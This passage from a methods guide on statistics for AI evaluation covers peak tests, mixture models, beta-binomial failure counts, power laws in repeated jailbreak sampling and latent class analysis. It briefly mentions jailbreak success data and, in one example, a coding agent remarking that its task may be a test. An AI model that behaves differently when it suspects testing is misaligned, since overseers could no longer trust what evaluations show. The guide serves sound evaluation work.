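Skewness is the average cubed distance from the mean, and kurtosis is the average fourth power of that distance. Both measure distance in standard deviations. A common rule treats b above 5/9, or about 0.556, as a sign of two peaks. Prompt 1 has b = 0.38 and Prompt 2 has b = 0.60, so the rule classifies both correctly.

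It is still a bad rule, because some distributions that don't contain two groups fall exactly on the threshold. A uniform distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 9/5, so b = 1/(9/5) = 5/9. An exponential distribution, which starts at its highest point and falls steadily, has a skewness of 2 and a kurtosis of 9, so b = (4 + 1)/9 = 5/9.

A slightly more lopsided distribution crosses the threshold with only one peak. The square of a standard normal variable, for example, has b = 0.60, the same as Prompt 2. Harm scores from a mostly safe model often have this shape, with a pile near 0 and a long tail. The coefficient also misses second peaks. In an equal mix of two bell curves with the same spread, a second peak appears once the means are just over two standard deviations apart, but b doesn't pass 5/9 until they are 3.7 standard deviations apart.

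### The dip test

The dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan introduced in 1985, uses the cumulative curve Fₙ(x), the share of the n scores at or below x. If a distribution has one peak, its cumulative curve bends upward before the peak and downward after it. The dip is the distance from Fₙ to the nearest curve of that shape:

D = min over F in U of [ max over x of |Fₙ(x) − F(x)| ]

Here U is the set of single-peaked distributions. For each candidate F, the inner step finds the largest vertical gap between the two curves, and the outer step picks the F with the smallest such gap. The dip reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the scores have one value and half have another.

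To get a p-value, the evaluator needs to know how large the dip could be by chance alone. In *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations*, Mächler follows the Hartigans in using the uniform distribution for this. The p-value is the probability that a uniform sample of the same size has a dip at least as large as the observed one. The uniform is a cautious choice because samples from a flat distribution show chance humps more easily than samples from a curved one. Mächler gets p ≈ 0.002 for the waiting times between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, a famous two-peaked data set. Quality ratings of 63 statistics departments have a dip of 0.0595 and p = 0.087, which is weak evidence at best of more than one peak.

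Mächler confirms in *p-values for the dip test* that 10% of uniform samples of 100 have a dip above 0.0471. Dips that arise by chance are inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the 10% threshold for 200 scores is about 0.0471 × √(100/200) = 0.033.

### Silverman's test

Silverman's test, from 1981, starts by drawing a smooth curve through the scores. It places a small bell curve of width h on every score Xᵢ and adds them up:

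f̂(x) = (1 / (n h √(2π))) Σᵢ exp(−(x − Xᵢ)² / (2h²))

The number of peaks depends on the width h, which is called the bandwidth. In *multimode*, Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal (2018) smoothed the thicknesses of 485 Mexican stamps from 1872 and found two peaks with one standard rule for choosing the bandwidth and nine with another.

Silverman's solution was to make the bandwidth itself the statistic. The critical bandwidth h₁ is the smallest h at which the curve has only one peak. It is about 4.0 for Prompt 1 and 10.4 for Prompt 2, where it takes much more smoothing to merge the two humps. A bootstrap, which creates artificial samples from the data, then shows whether h₁ is surprisingly large:

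1. Draw n scores at random from the data, with replacement, and add to each a normal random number with standard deviation h₁.
2. Shrink the results towards their mean by a factor of (1 + h₁²/s²)^(−1/2), where s is the standard deviation of the original scores. This removes the extra spread that the added noise causes.
3. Find the critical bandwidth of the new sample.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The p-value is the share of new samples with a critical bandwidth of at least h₁.

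The new samples come from a curve with exactly one peak that otherwise resembles the data. Hall and York proved in 2001 that this procedure doesn't reach the intended error rate, however large the sample is. A few isolated extreme scores can also determine h₁ on their own. Hall and York's version of the test counts peaks only inside a fixed interval and corrects the p-value. It suits judge scores because they have a known minimum and maximum.

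### The excess-mass test

The excess-mass test compares how much of the data rises above a chosen height when the analyst may use one interval and when the analyst may use two. For a height λ and k intervals C₁ to C_k, the excess mass is

E_k(λ) = max Σₘ [ Pₙ(Cₘ) − λ|Cₘ| ]

where Pₙ(Cₘ) is the share of scores in an interval, |Cₘ| is its length, and the maximum is over all choices of k separate intervals. The test statistic is the largest gain from allowing a second interval:

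Δ = max over λ of [ E₂(λ) − E₁(λ) ]

For Prompt 2, spreading each score evenly over the ten points around it turns the table into a histogram with five columns. With λ set at a height of 40 runs per column, two intervals, around 20 and 40, each capture 20 runs above that height, or 40 in total. A single interval captures at most 20, whether it covers one tall column or all three middle columns (20 + 20 − 20 = 20). The second interval therefore adds 20 runs out of 200, so Δ = 0.10, and no other height gives a larger gain. For Prompt 1 the gain is zero at every height.

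With one peak as the null hypothesis, Δ is exactly twice the dip, so the two tests can differ only in how they calculate the p-value, but that difference matters a great deal. In *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass*, Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal (2016) ran the tests on samples from ten single-peaked distributions. With 1,000 points and a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, the dip test raised a false alarm in fewer than 0.2% of samples. Silverman's test also raised very few. A test that hardly ever raises a false alarm will also miss many real second peaks.

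Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues therefore proposed calculating the p-value for Δ from samples that resemble the data. They smooth the scores until one peak remains, as Silverman did, and then adjust the curve near its peak to match the sharpness of the original. With 50 points from one of the single-peaked distributions, their test raised false alarms in 6.4% of samples at a nominal 5% level, and the dip test did so in 0.6%. Their test is probably the best default for scores on a fine scale. But no test was always best at finding real second peaks, and Hall and York's version did better on a distribution with a small one.

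### False alarms from tied scores

None of these tests is designed for a judge that gives only multiples of ten. The dip of Prompt 1's scores is 0.12, more than three times the 10% point, so the standard dip test would indicate more than one peak, with a p-value far below 0.001.

The ties cause this. Prompt 1 has 48 runs at exactly 20, so its cumulative curve jumps by 48/200 = 0.24 there. A single-peaked cumulative curve can jump only at its peak. If the peak is at 30, the curve can match the larger jump there, but at 20 it can get no closer than the middle of the jump, which leaves a gap of 0.12 on either side. According to the manual *Package {diptest}*, the standard software gets its p-values from continuous uniform random numbers, which almost never tie.

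The evaluator can fix this by rounding simulated scores in the same way, so that the null distribution accounts for ties. For Prompt 1, the evaluator can draw 200 values from a bell curve with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 9.4, round each to the nearest ten and calculate the dip. The actual scores have a standard deviation of 9.8, but some of that comes from rounding. Repeating the simulation several thousand times gives the null distribution. For Prompt 2, the matching bell curve has a standard deviation of 13.1.

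| Result | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dip of the raw scores | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 10% point for 200 scores without ties | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Rounded single-peaked samples with at least as large a dip | about 85% | under 1% |

The false alarm for Prompt 1 disappears, while Prompt 2 still shows clear evidence of a second peak. The rounded samples for Prompt 1 have about 81 scores at 30 and 48 each at 20 and 40, which almost exactly matches the counts from the judge.

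If the scores cluster near 0, a skewed curve with one peak is a better null than a bell curve, and Silverman's curve at the critical bandwidth is a reasonable choice. Samples from Silverman's own bootstrap also need rounding, because the noise it adds removes the ties between scores.

The *multimode* software breaks ties by adding a small random amount to each score, up to half the smallest gap between two different scores. This works well if the judge only uses multiples of ten. But if one run scores 31, the smallest gap becomes 1, so the software adds at most half a point and the spikes at multiples of ten remain.

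Simulating rounding can't correct for every scoring habit. If a judge often gives 20 and 40 but rarely 30, an evaluator who simulates even rounding will confirm two peaks that come only from the judge's habit. The evaluator then has to rescore the runs with another judge or another scoring range.

### Small and overlapping groups

Failure to detect a second peak is weak evidence for a single kind of behaviour. In *critband*, Zhang and Wang (2026) drew 600 points from each of two mixtures in which two equally common groups had means 2.5 standard deviations apart. Both mixtures have two peaks, but the peak test gave p-values of 0.251 and 0.055. Mixture-model fitting selected two components for the same kinds of data, because it also uses the shape of the distribution away from the peaks.

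Rare modes are even harder to detect. A group with weight π can add at most π/2 to the dip, because a single-peaked curve can always pass halfway between leaving the group out and including it. A 2% mode therefore adds at most 0.01, however extreme its scores are. With 200 runs, the dip must exceed about 0.033 to be significant at the 10% level, so the test will almost always miss such a mode.

The table shows roughly how many runs it takes for the largest possible contribution to equal the 10% point.

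| Mode weight | Largest contribution to the dip | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 90 |
| 5% | 0.025 | 350 |
| 2% | 0.01 | 2,200 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 8,900 |

These figures assume complete separation between the groups, and any overlap raises them.

A sample of 200 runs has a 98% chance of including at least one run from a mode that produces 2% of runs, and on average it includes four. If four runs score 90 and all the others score below 20, the evaluator can see the separate group without a test. The judge may have scored those four wrongly, so the evaluator should read them and score them again. For rare harmful behaviour, reading the highest-scoring runs is a better use of time than testing for peaks.

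### Testing many prompts

If an evaluator tests 300 prompts at the 5% level and every prompt's score distribution has only one peak, a well-calibrated test will still flag about 15 prompts. The standard dip test would flag fewer if the scores had no ties, but it could flag nearly all 300 if many scores were tied.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/300 = 0.00017 here. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The smallest p-value an evaluator can properly report from B simulated samples is 1/(B + 1), so reaching the corrected level takes at least 5,999 samples.

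The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged prompts, for example to 10%. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the kth with a limit of k × 0.10/300, and flags every prompt up to the last one whose p-value is below its limit. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0009, 0.002 and 0.003, and no later one is below its limit. The limits for these five are 0.00033, 0.00067, 0.0010, 0.0013 and 0.0017, so the evaluator flags the first three prompts, whereas Bonferroni would have flagged only the first.

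The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is usually better for screening, because the evaluator can run the flagged prompts again. If the evaluator reruns three prompts, Bonferroni's limit for the new runs is 0.05/3 = 0.017, which is much easier to meet.

Either correction has to cover every test the evaluator tried. Three peak tests and two judges on 300 prompts make 1,800 tests, and an evaluator who reports only the most striking combination of test and judge will find second peaks in almost any model. An evaluator is safer choosing one test, one judge and one scoring range before looking at the scores.

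## Fitting mixture models and choosing the number of components

Peak tests miss rare or overlapping groups. A mixture model can often find them because it uses the shape of the whole distribution. But the evaluator has to assume a shape for each group, and a wrong assumption can produce components that don't correspond to anything in the AI model's behaviour.

### The expectation-maximisation algorithm

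The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between two steps, each of which is easy given the result of the other. One step assigns runs to groups using the current estimates of each group's average and spread, and the other recalculates those estimates from the assignments.

Prompt 2 from the previous section has 200 runs and two humps. Suppose the evaluator fits two normal components with a shared standard deviation, starting from equal weights, means of 20 and 40 and a standard deviation of 10. The first step gives every run a responsibility, which is the probability under the current guess that the run came from component 2:

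rᵢ = π₂ f₂(xᵢ) / [π₁ f₁(xᵢ) + π₂ f₂(xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is the score of run i, and f₁ and f₂ are the densities of the two components.

| Score | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 30 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| Responsibility of component 2 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 |

The second step treats the responsibilities as fractional memberships and re-estimates everything else:

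π₂ = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ

μ₂ = Σᵢ rᵢ xᵢ / Σᵢ rᵢ

σ² = (1/n) Σᵢ [(1 − rᵢ)(xᵢ − μ₁)² + rᵢ(xᵢ − μ₂)²]

The mean of component 1 is calculated the same way, with 1 − rᵢ in place of rᵢ. After one round the means are 19.6 and 40.4 and the standard deviation is 8.5. After six rounds the means have settled at 18.0 and 42.0, with a standard deviation of 6.0. The weights stay at 0.5 because the scores are symmetrical.

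A round of EM never lowers the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under the fitted model. But EM can stop at a fit that doesn't have the highest likelihood. For example, if both means start at 30, every responsibility is 0.5 and both means stay at 30. Evaluators should therefore run EM from many starting points and keep the fit with the highest likelihood.

The highest likelihood can also belong to a meaningless fit. If each component has its own standard deviation, one component can centre on a single run, and the likelihood then grows without limit as that component's standard deviation shrinks towards zero. A shared standard deviation usually prevents this, but not when scores are heavily rounded, since five narrow components could centre exactly on Prompt 2's five distinct scores. We can fix this by replacing the density at each score with the probability of the interval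 that rounds to it, such as 15 to 25 for a score of 20. For Prompt 2, this lowers the standard deviation from 6.0 to 5.3 and barely changes the means. The comparisons below use the interval version.

### The Bayesian information criterion

An extra component never makes the best fit worse, so the likelihood alone can't choose the number of components. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, charges for each parameter:

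BIC = −2 ln L + p ln n

In the formula BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L, L is the highest likelihood the model reaches, p is the number of free parameters, and n is the number of runs. A lower BIC is better. A single normal has two parameters. Two normals with a shared standard deviation have four, because the weights sum to 1 and the second therefore follows from the first. With 200 runs, the two extra parameters add 2 × ln 200 = 10.6 to the penalty term p ln n.

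For Prompt 2, −2 ln L falls from 685.1 with one component to 612.1 with two, so BIC falls from 695.7 to 633.3. For Prompt 1, which has a single hump, no distribution could lower −2 ln L by more than 3.7 from its one-component value. This is less than BIC's penalty for the extra parameters, so BIC is lower with one component.

BIC is far more sensitive to rare groups than the dip test. Suppose 196 runs average 10, four runs average 90, and the standard deviation within each group is 5. A two-component model then has a BIC about 309 lower than a one-component model, although the dip test would almost certainly miss the second group. The four runs still might not be a behavioural mode, because they could be judge errors or the end of a long tail.

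### Why the likelihood-ratio test fails

An evaluator who wants a p-value might try the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is the improvement in fit without BIC's charge:

Λ = 2 (ln L₂ − ln L₁)

L₁ and L₂ are the highest likelihoods with one and two components. Under Wilks's 1938 theorem, the likelihood ratio statistic Λ normally has a chi-squared null distribution, with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. But the theorem needs regularity conditions that often fail, as the review *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) explains.

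Mixtures violate the conditions because a single component can be written as a two-component mixture in many ways, either with equal means and any weights or with a second weight of zero and any second mean. *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models* (2025) describes what goes wrong in each case. When the components are equal, the data can't determine the weight, and the matrix that measures how precisely the data determine the other parameters is singular. When the second weight is zero, it lies on the edge of its permitted range, and the data can't determine the second component. In some problems of this kind, Λ tends to infinity as the sample grows, even when the simpler model is true.

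The usual replacement is the parametric bootstrap, which McLachlan proposed for mixtures in 1987. It gets the null distribution by simulation, much as the rounded samples did for the dip test. *An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) gives the procedure, to which judge scores add only the rounding:

1. Fit one component and two components to the data, and calculate Λ.
2. Draw n scores from the fitted one-component model and round them as the judge does.
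3. Fit both models to the simulated scores and calculate Λ again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of simulated values at least as large as the real one.

If the p-value is small, the evaluator then compares two components with three, and so on, stopping at the first comparison that isn't significant. The evaluator should use as many EM starts for the simulated data as for the real data, because extra starts can only raise Λ. For Prompt 1, Λ is at most 3.7. For Prompt 2 it is 73.0, which samples of 200 from a single normal would almost never reach.

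The bootstrap corrects the null distribution, but it still tests whether the scores come from one normal distribution. The test would also reject that hypothesis if the scores came from a single kind of behaviour but were skewed.

### More runs can mean more components

The Bayesian approach treats the number of components as another unknown. The evaluator assigns each possible number a prior probability, then uses the data to update it to a posterior probability. Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components*, simulated data from three normal components, and the posterior concentrated on three as the sample grew. They warn that such estimates are meaningful only to the extent that the assumed component shapes are correct.

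Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) proved in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components* that if the assumed component shapes are even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any particular finite number of components goes to zero as the data grow. With enough data, the evaluator would assign almost no probability to there being two components, or three, or fifty.

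The theorem applies when the true distribution is not a finite mixture of components with the assumed shape, but such mixtures can approximate it arbitrarily closely and the prior gives some weight to the close approximations. The family of shapes must also meet three conditions: similar parameters give similar distributions, only one set of components can produce a given mixture, and extreme parameters make a component either very flat or very narrow. Normal components with unknown means and variances meet all three.

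The proof starts from the fact that, as the data grow, the posterior concentrates on mixtures ever closer to the true distribution. But for any k, mixtures of k or fewer components stay at least some minimum distance from it. Once the posterior has concentrated within that distance, it gives almost no probability to k or fewer components.

Even a small error in the assumed shape of the components can make the posterior favour too many of them. Cai and colleagues mixed two normal components and replaced 1% of the data with draws from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. As the sample grew, the posterior shifted towards ever larger numbers of components. The same happened with gene-activity data from mouse brain cells. With 100 cells, the posterior matched the known number of cell types, but it exceeded that number as the sample grew towards 3,008 cells. Capping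 the number of components doesn't help, because the posterior then usually concentrates at the cap.

A simple calculation shows that BIC has the same problem, although the theorem does not address it. Suppose an AI model gives one kind of answer, with slightly skewed scores, and adding a second normal component to the mixture improves the average log-likelihood by 0.01 per run. Over n runs, −2 ln L falls by 0.02n, while the penalty for two extra parameters is 2 ln n, so BIC favours the second component above about 650 runs. If a third component would add another 0.001 per run, BIC favours it above about 9,100 runs. An evaluator with 200 runs would therefore report one component, and an evaluator with 10,000 runs would report three, for the same behaviour.

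Judge scores are bounded, rounded and often concentrated near zero, so they are never exactly normal. We have no reason to expect clusters of text embeddings to be normal either.

Because the theorem concerns unlimited data, Cai and colleagues allow that the posterior may still be useful in a finite sample if the analyst accounts for how the result depends on sample size. An evaluator can do this by refitting the model to 100, 200 and 400 of the runs. If the number of components rises, the increase may be real, since a rare mode may appear only in larger samples. A new component far from the others may be such a mode, while one that overlaps an existing component is probably correcting that component's shape.

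### Better shapes and merged components

More flexible component shapes reduce the problem. Chacón (2016), in *Mixture model modal clustering*, drew 500 points from a skew-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with one peak, and needed three normal components to fit them, although a single skew-normal component would have been enough. *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) also reports that non-normal components often give a much better estimate of the number of clusters. But the theorem still applies unless the new component shape is exactly right.

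Another option is to tolerate some misfit. *Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures* (2024) proposes a criterion that allows each component to differ somewhat from its assumed shape, and proves that under certain conditions the criterion finds the correct number of components in large datasets. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) extends the idea beyond mixtures. It is hard for an evaluator to decide how much misfit to allow, because nobody knows in advance how far a judge's scores for one kind of answer will depart from a bell curve.

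A mixture model can fit the overall distribution well even when it has the wrong number of components. Normal mixtures can approximate any density, and *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues, 2022) describes the trade-off as an arbitrarily good density estimate with too many components. In the paper's simulations and gene-expression data, assuming the wrong component shape could inflate the number of clusters considerably, but the results were often still interpretable.

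Chacón therefore keeps the fitted density and merges the components that lead to the same peak. The method starts at each component's mean and climbs the density by repeating one calculation:

x ← Σₖ wₖ(x) μₖ/σₖ² / Σₖ wₖ(x)/σₖ²

The weight wₖ(x) is the responsibility of component k for a score of x. Components belong to the same group if climbing from their means leads to the same peak.

Suppose EM fits three components to a set of harm scores:

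| Component | Weight | Mean | Standard deviation | Where the climb ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 4 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 16 | 6 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 60 | 8 | 60 |

The calculation starts at 16, moves to 11.9 and then 10.7, and settles at 10.5. Component 2 was only describing the upper tail of component 1, so the evaluator merges components 1 and 2 and reports two groups, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

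Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, used a version of this method to estimate how many distinct actions people demonstrate to a robot in the same situation. For each situation, they fitted normal mixtures with 1 to 20 components by EM from several starts and chose the fit with the lowest BIC. They then drew 4,096 points from the fitted density, moved each one uphill to a peak, and counted the distinct peaks.

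On four simulated navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 known routes, the average estimates of the number of modes were 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92. On five standard robot benchmarks, they were between 1.0 and 1.2, although earlier work had used those benchmarks to test whether robots can learn several alternative actions. On a surgical grasping task with two correct approaches, the estimate was 2.27 for sequences of 30 actions and 1.47 for sequences of 10. The estimated number of modes can therefore depend on how much of the behaviour the analyst examines.

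Datres and colleagues ignored any peak with less than 2.5% of the probability. That is reasonable for counting common strategies, but it would remove the rare modes that safety evaluators look for. Merging also joins real groups that share a peak, such as the heights of men and women, so the evaluator loses some of the mixture model's ability to find overlapping groups. In return, the number of peaks depends much less on the assumed shape than the number of components does.

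### Failure counts per prompt

Many evaluations record only how often each prompt fails. Any components in such data are kinds of prompt.

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 prompts 20 times each, and 10% of all runs fail. If every prompt has the same 10% failure rate, the number of failures per prompt has a binomial distribution with a variance of 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8. If the rates differ, the variance is larger. The beta-binomial model assumes that each prompt has its own rate θ, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The probability of k failures in n runs is then

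P(k) = C(n, k) B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs fail, and B is the beta function. With an average rate μ = α/(α + β), the variance is

n μ(1 − μ) [1 + (n − 1)ρ], where ρ = 1/(α + β + 1)

The quantity ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. For a Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution it is 0.5, so the variance is 1.8 × 10.5 = 18.9. If ten prompts always fail and the other 90 never do, ρ is 1 and the variance is 36.

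| Expected number of prompts | Same 10% rate | Beta(0.1, 0.9) rates | Ten always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 12.2 | 69.2 | 90 |
| 1 to 5 failures | 86.7 | 17.4 | 0 |
| 6 to 14 failures | 1.1 | 9.3 | 0 |
| 15 to 19 failures | 0.0 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 20 failures | 0.0 | 0.7 | 10 |
| Variance of the count | 1.8 | 18.9 | 36 |

When α and β are both below 1, the beta distribution is U-shaped, with most of its probability near 0 and 1. Smaller parameters make it look more like two groups. With Beta(0.01, 0.09), about 87 of 100 prompts never fail in 20 runs, seven fail every time, and the variance of the number of failures per prompt is 32.9. Most people would see two kinds of prompt in these results, although the underlying failure rates vary continuously.

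The alternative is a binomial mixture, in which each prompt belongs to one of a few groups and each group has a fixed failure rate. EM fits it as before, with binomial probabilities in place of normal densities. When there are few runs per prompt, this model can be impossible to tell apart from one in which failure rates follow a beta distribution. The distribution of counts from n runs depends only on the first n moments of the failure rate θ, and m groups can match the first 2m − 1 moments of any beta distribution, so the two models can predict identical counts when n ≤ 2m − 1.

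For example, suppose 10.9% of prompts fail 70.7% of the time and the rest fail 2.6% of the time. With three runs per prompt, this two-group model gives exactly the same distribution of failure counts as failure rates drawn from Beta(0.1, 0.9), so even a million prompts wouldn't distinguish the two models. With 20 runs per prompt, about 53 of 100 prompts would have no failures under the two-group model, compared with 69 under the beta distribution.

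More runs per prompt help most in deciding whether prompts fall into distinct groups or vary over a continuous range, especially for prompts with intermediate counts. The standard error of a rate near 50% is 11 percentage points with 20 runs and 3.5 points with 200. After the reruns, rates that cluster around a few values favour groups, while evenly spread rates favour a continuous range. The evaluator can also fit both models to half of the runs and check which better predicts the other half, or look for a feature that the high-rate prompts share.

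### Fitting the counts in practice

Real counts are often U-shaped. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, 79.7% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. The correlation between runs of the same problem had a median of 0.744 across models, which corresponds to a beta distribution with α + β of about 0.34. Zhou and colleagues note that the beta fit is sensitive when the parameters are this small. With five runs per problem, a mixture of three groups of problems could exactly match the distribution of counts predicted by any beta distribution, so their data can't show whether the problems fall into distinct kinds.

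The evaluator should fit α and β to the counts rather than the observed rates, because an observed rate from a few runs includes sampling noise. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of this fit with 159 prompts. Estimates from ten runs per prompt were much more precise than those from five, and estimates from 50 were nearly as precise as those from 1,000.

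Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fitted mixtures of one to four beta distributions and used BIC to choose the number. With five runs on each of 3,600 science questions, BIC chose one component for every AI model. There may still be more than one kind of question, because a single U-shaped beta can resemble a mixture of two. From five runs per question, the fitted distributions predicted two measures of success over 60 runs with an average error of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for a calculation from the raw rates.

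An evaluator can also estimate each prompt's failure rate without deciding how many groups there are. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives each prompt's rate a Beta(α, β) prior, so after r failures in n runs the rate has a Beta(α + r, β + n − r) distribution. If the prior is Beta(0.1, 0.9), a prompt with no failures in 20 runs has an expected rate of 0.5%, and one with ten failures has an expected rate of 48%. The method also gives a distribution for the number of prompts whose rate exceeds a chosen threshold, which may be enough for a safety decision.

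### Stable refusers and a variable region

A spread of rates can easily look like two groups, as it did in Larsen's study of 876 harmful requests. Larsen plotted the consistency of each request's labels against how often the model complied, and saw two main regions. Most requests were "stable refusers", which the model nearly always refused. A smaller set formed a variable region, where the label changed from run to run.

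Larsen didn't fit a mixture model, and the plot doesn't show that the regions are separate. If the prompts' compliance rates followed a single Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution, about 70% of prompts would give the same result in all 20 runs and the rest would vary, with no boundary between the two groups. The relation between compliance and inconsistency is also partly automatic, because with two labels, a request that gets compliance in 5% of runs has 95% agreement, and one that gets it in 40% of runs has 60% agreement, whatever the reason for the compliance.

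The topic of the request is better evidence of distinct kinds. Of 112 requests identified by keyword as involving copyright, 89.3% were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed), while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Larsen presents this analysis as exploratory, but it suggests that much of the variable region consists of requests where the model's training didn't settle what counts as harmful.

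The share of requests that changed label depends on the scoring. Across the four models, it averaged 24.9% with separate labels for refusal, partial help and compliance, 17.8% when partial help counted as compliance, and 11.4% when it counted as refusal. Using a different judge raised Llama's share from 27.3% to 32%. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, but the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of those requests. Errors like these move prompts from zero failures into the middle of the distribution, making two separate groups look more like a continuous range.

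### Power laws in repeated sampling

A prompt with failure rate θ has no failures in k runs with probability (1 − θ)ᵏ, which falls exponentially with k. But earlier studies found that averages over many problems improve much more slowly, as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the spread of rates across prompts explains this difference.

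They used data from small models attempting 128 mathematics problems and from jailbreak attempts on leading models with 159 harmful prompts. On each individual problem or prompt, the chance of no success in k attempts fell exponentially, as expected. The average fell slowly because a few problems had extremely low success rates, and these came to dominate once the model had solved the easy ones. If the rates follow a beta distribution, the average chance of no success after many attempts is approximately

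[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] k^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved a more general result, for the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost the same quantity once most problems are solved. It follows a power law with exponent b when the density of rates near zero is proportional to θ^(b−1), and, under mild conditions, only then.

The three sets of prompts from the earlier example behave very differently as the number of runs grows:

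| Runs per prompt | Same 10% rate | Beta(0.1, 0.9) rates | Ten always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.2 prompts without a failure | 69.2 | 90 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 59.0 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 46.9 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 0.0 | 37.3 | 90 |

Each tenfold increase in runs cuts the values in the beta column by about a fifth, because 10^(−0.1) = 0.79. A power law is therefore a sign of many prompts with low but varied failure rates. In the jailbreak data, Llama 3 8B didn't follow a power law. Every prompt succeeded against it within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very resistant prompts to slow the average's decline.

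Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that fitting the distribution of rates gives the exponent with far less sampling than fitting a line to the curve, so the method is attractive for forecasting rare failures at deployment scale. But the forecast depends on the shape of the distribution near zero, and small samples provide little information about that shape. After 20 runs, a prompt that never fails and a prompt that fails once in 1,000 runs will almost always look the same. The predicted fall from 69 clean prompts to 37 therefore comes mostly from the assumed beta distribution. An evaluator who assumed that some prompts never fail could fit similar counts and predict a much smaller fall.

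## Latent class analysis of several behaviours in each run

Several yes/no results from the same run can reveal latent states that a single result can't. For example, an evaluator studying a coding agent might record whether the agent mentions that the task could be a test, whether it asks permission before changing files, and whether it ends with a formal report. If these behaviours occur together more often than chance would predict, the runs may belong to different unobserved classes. Latent class analysis estimates how common each class is and how often its runs show each behaviour.

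### The model

The model assumes that every run belongs to exactly one of K classes. Class k has weight πₖ, and a run in that class shows behaviour j with probability ρⱼₖ. The model also assumes local independence, which means that the behaviours are unrelated once the class is known. The probability of the pattern in run i is then

P(yᵢ) = Σₖ πₖ Πⱼ ρⱼₖ^(yᵢⱼ) (1 − ρⱼₖ)^(1 − yᵢⱼ)

where yᵢⱼ is 1 if run i shows behaviour j and 0 if it doesn't. Each behaviour therefore contributes ρⱼₖ when it is present and 1 − ρⱼₖ when it is absent. The likelihood is the product of P(yᵢ) over all runs. As Xu, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Latent Class Analysis for Dichotomous Responses*, analysts usually maximise it with EM and choose K by BIC.

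Suppose class A has a weight of 10% and shows the three behaviours with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Class B has a weight of 90% and probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. In 1,000 runs we would expect these counts:

| Behaviours shown | Runs from A | Runs from B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 33.6 | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| First and second | 22.4 | 7.2 | 0.76 |
| First and third | 14.4 | 16.2 | 0.47 |
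| Second and third | 8.4 | 16.2 | 0.34 |
| First only | 9.6 | 64.8 | 0.13 |
| Second only | 5.6 | 64.8 | 0.08 |
| Third only | 3.6 | 145.8 | 0.02 |
| None | 2.4 | 583.2 | 0.004 |

A run with all three behaviours belongs to A with probability 33.6/(33.6 + 1.8) = 0.95. A run that mentions testing but shows neither of the other two behaviours belongs to A with probability 0.13. Although mentioning testing is eight times as likely in A as in B, this probability is low because B is nine times as common and the absence of the other two behaviours is less likely in A.

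If the three behaviours were unrelated, their overall rates of 17%, 16% and 24% would put all three in 6.5 of 1,000 runs, instead of 35.4. The model uses that excess to find the classes.

Evaluators should report the fitted πₖ and keep the probabilities for individual runs, rather than assign each run to its more likely class and count the runs in each. Counting here would put 65 runs in class A, nine of them wrongly, and miss 44 of the 100 runs that belong there. The estimated weight would be 6.5% instead of 10%.

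### How many classes the data can identify

Three yes/no behaviours have eight possible patterns, whose proportions add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers. A two-class model also has seven parameters (one free weight and six probabilities). The evaluator can therefore estimate the model, but it will usually fit perfectly, so the fit can't be used to check the model's assumptions.

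J behaviours give 2ᴶ − 1 independent proportions, and a model with K classes has K − 1 + KJ parameters. With five behaviours there are 31 proportions, only two more than the 29 parameters of a five-class model. A six-class model has 35 parameters, so it can't be identified.

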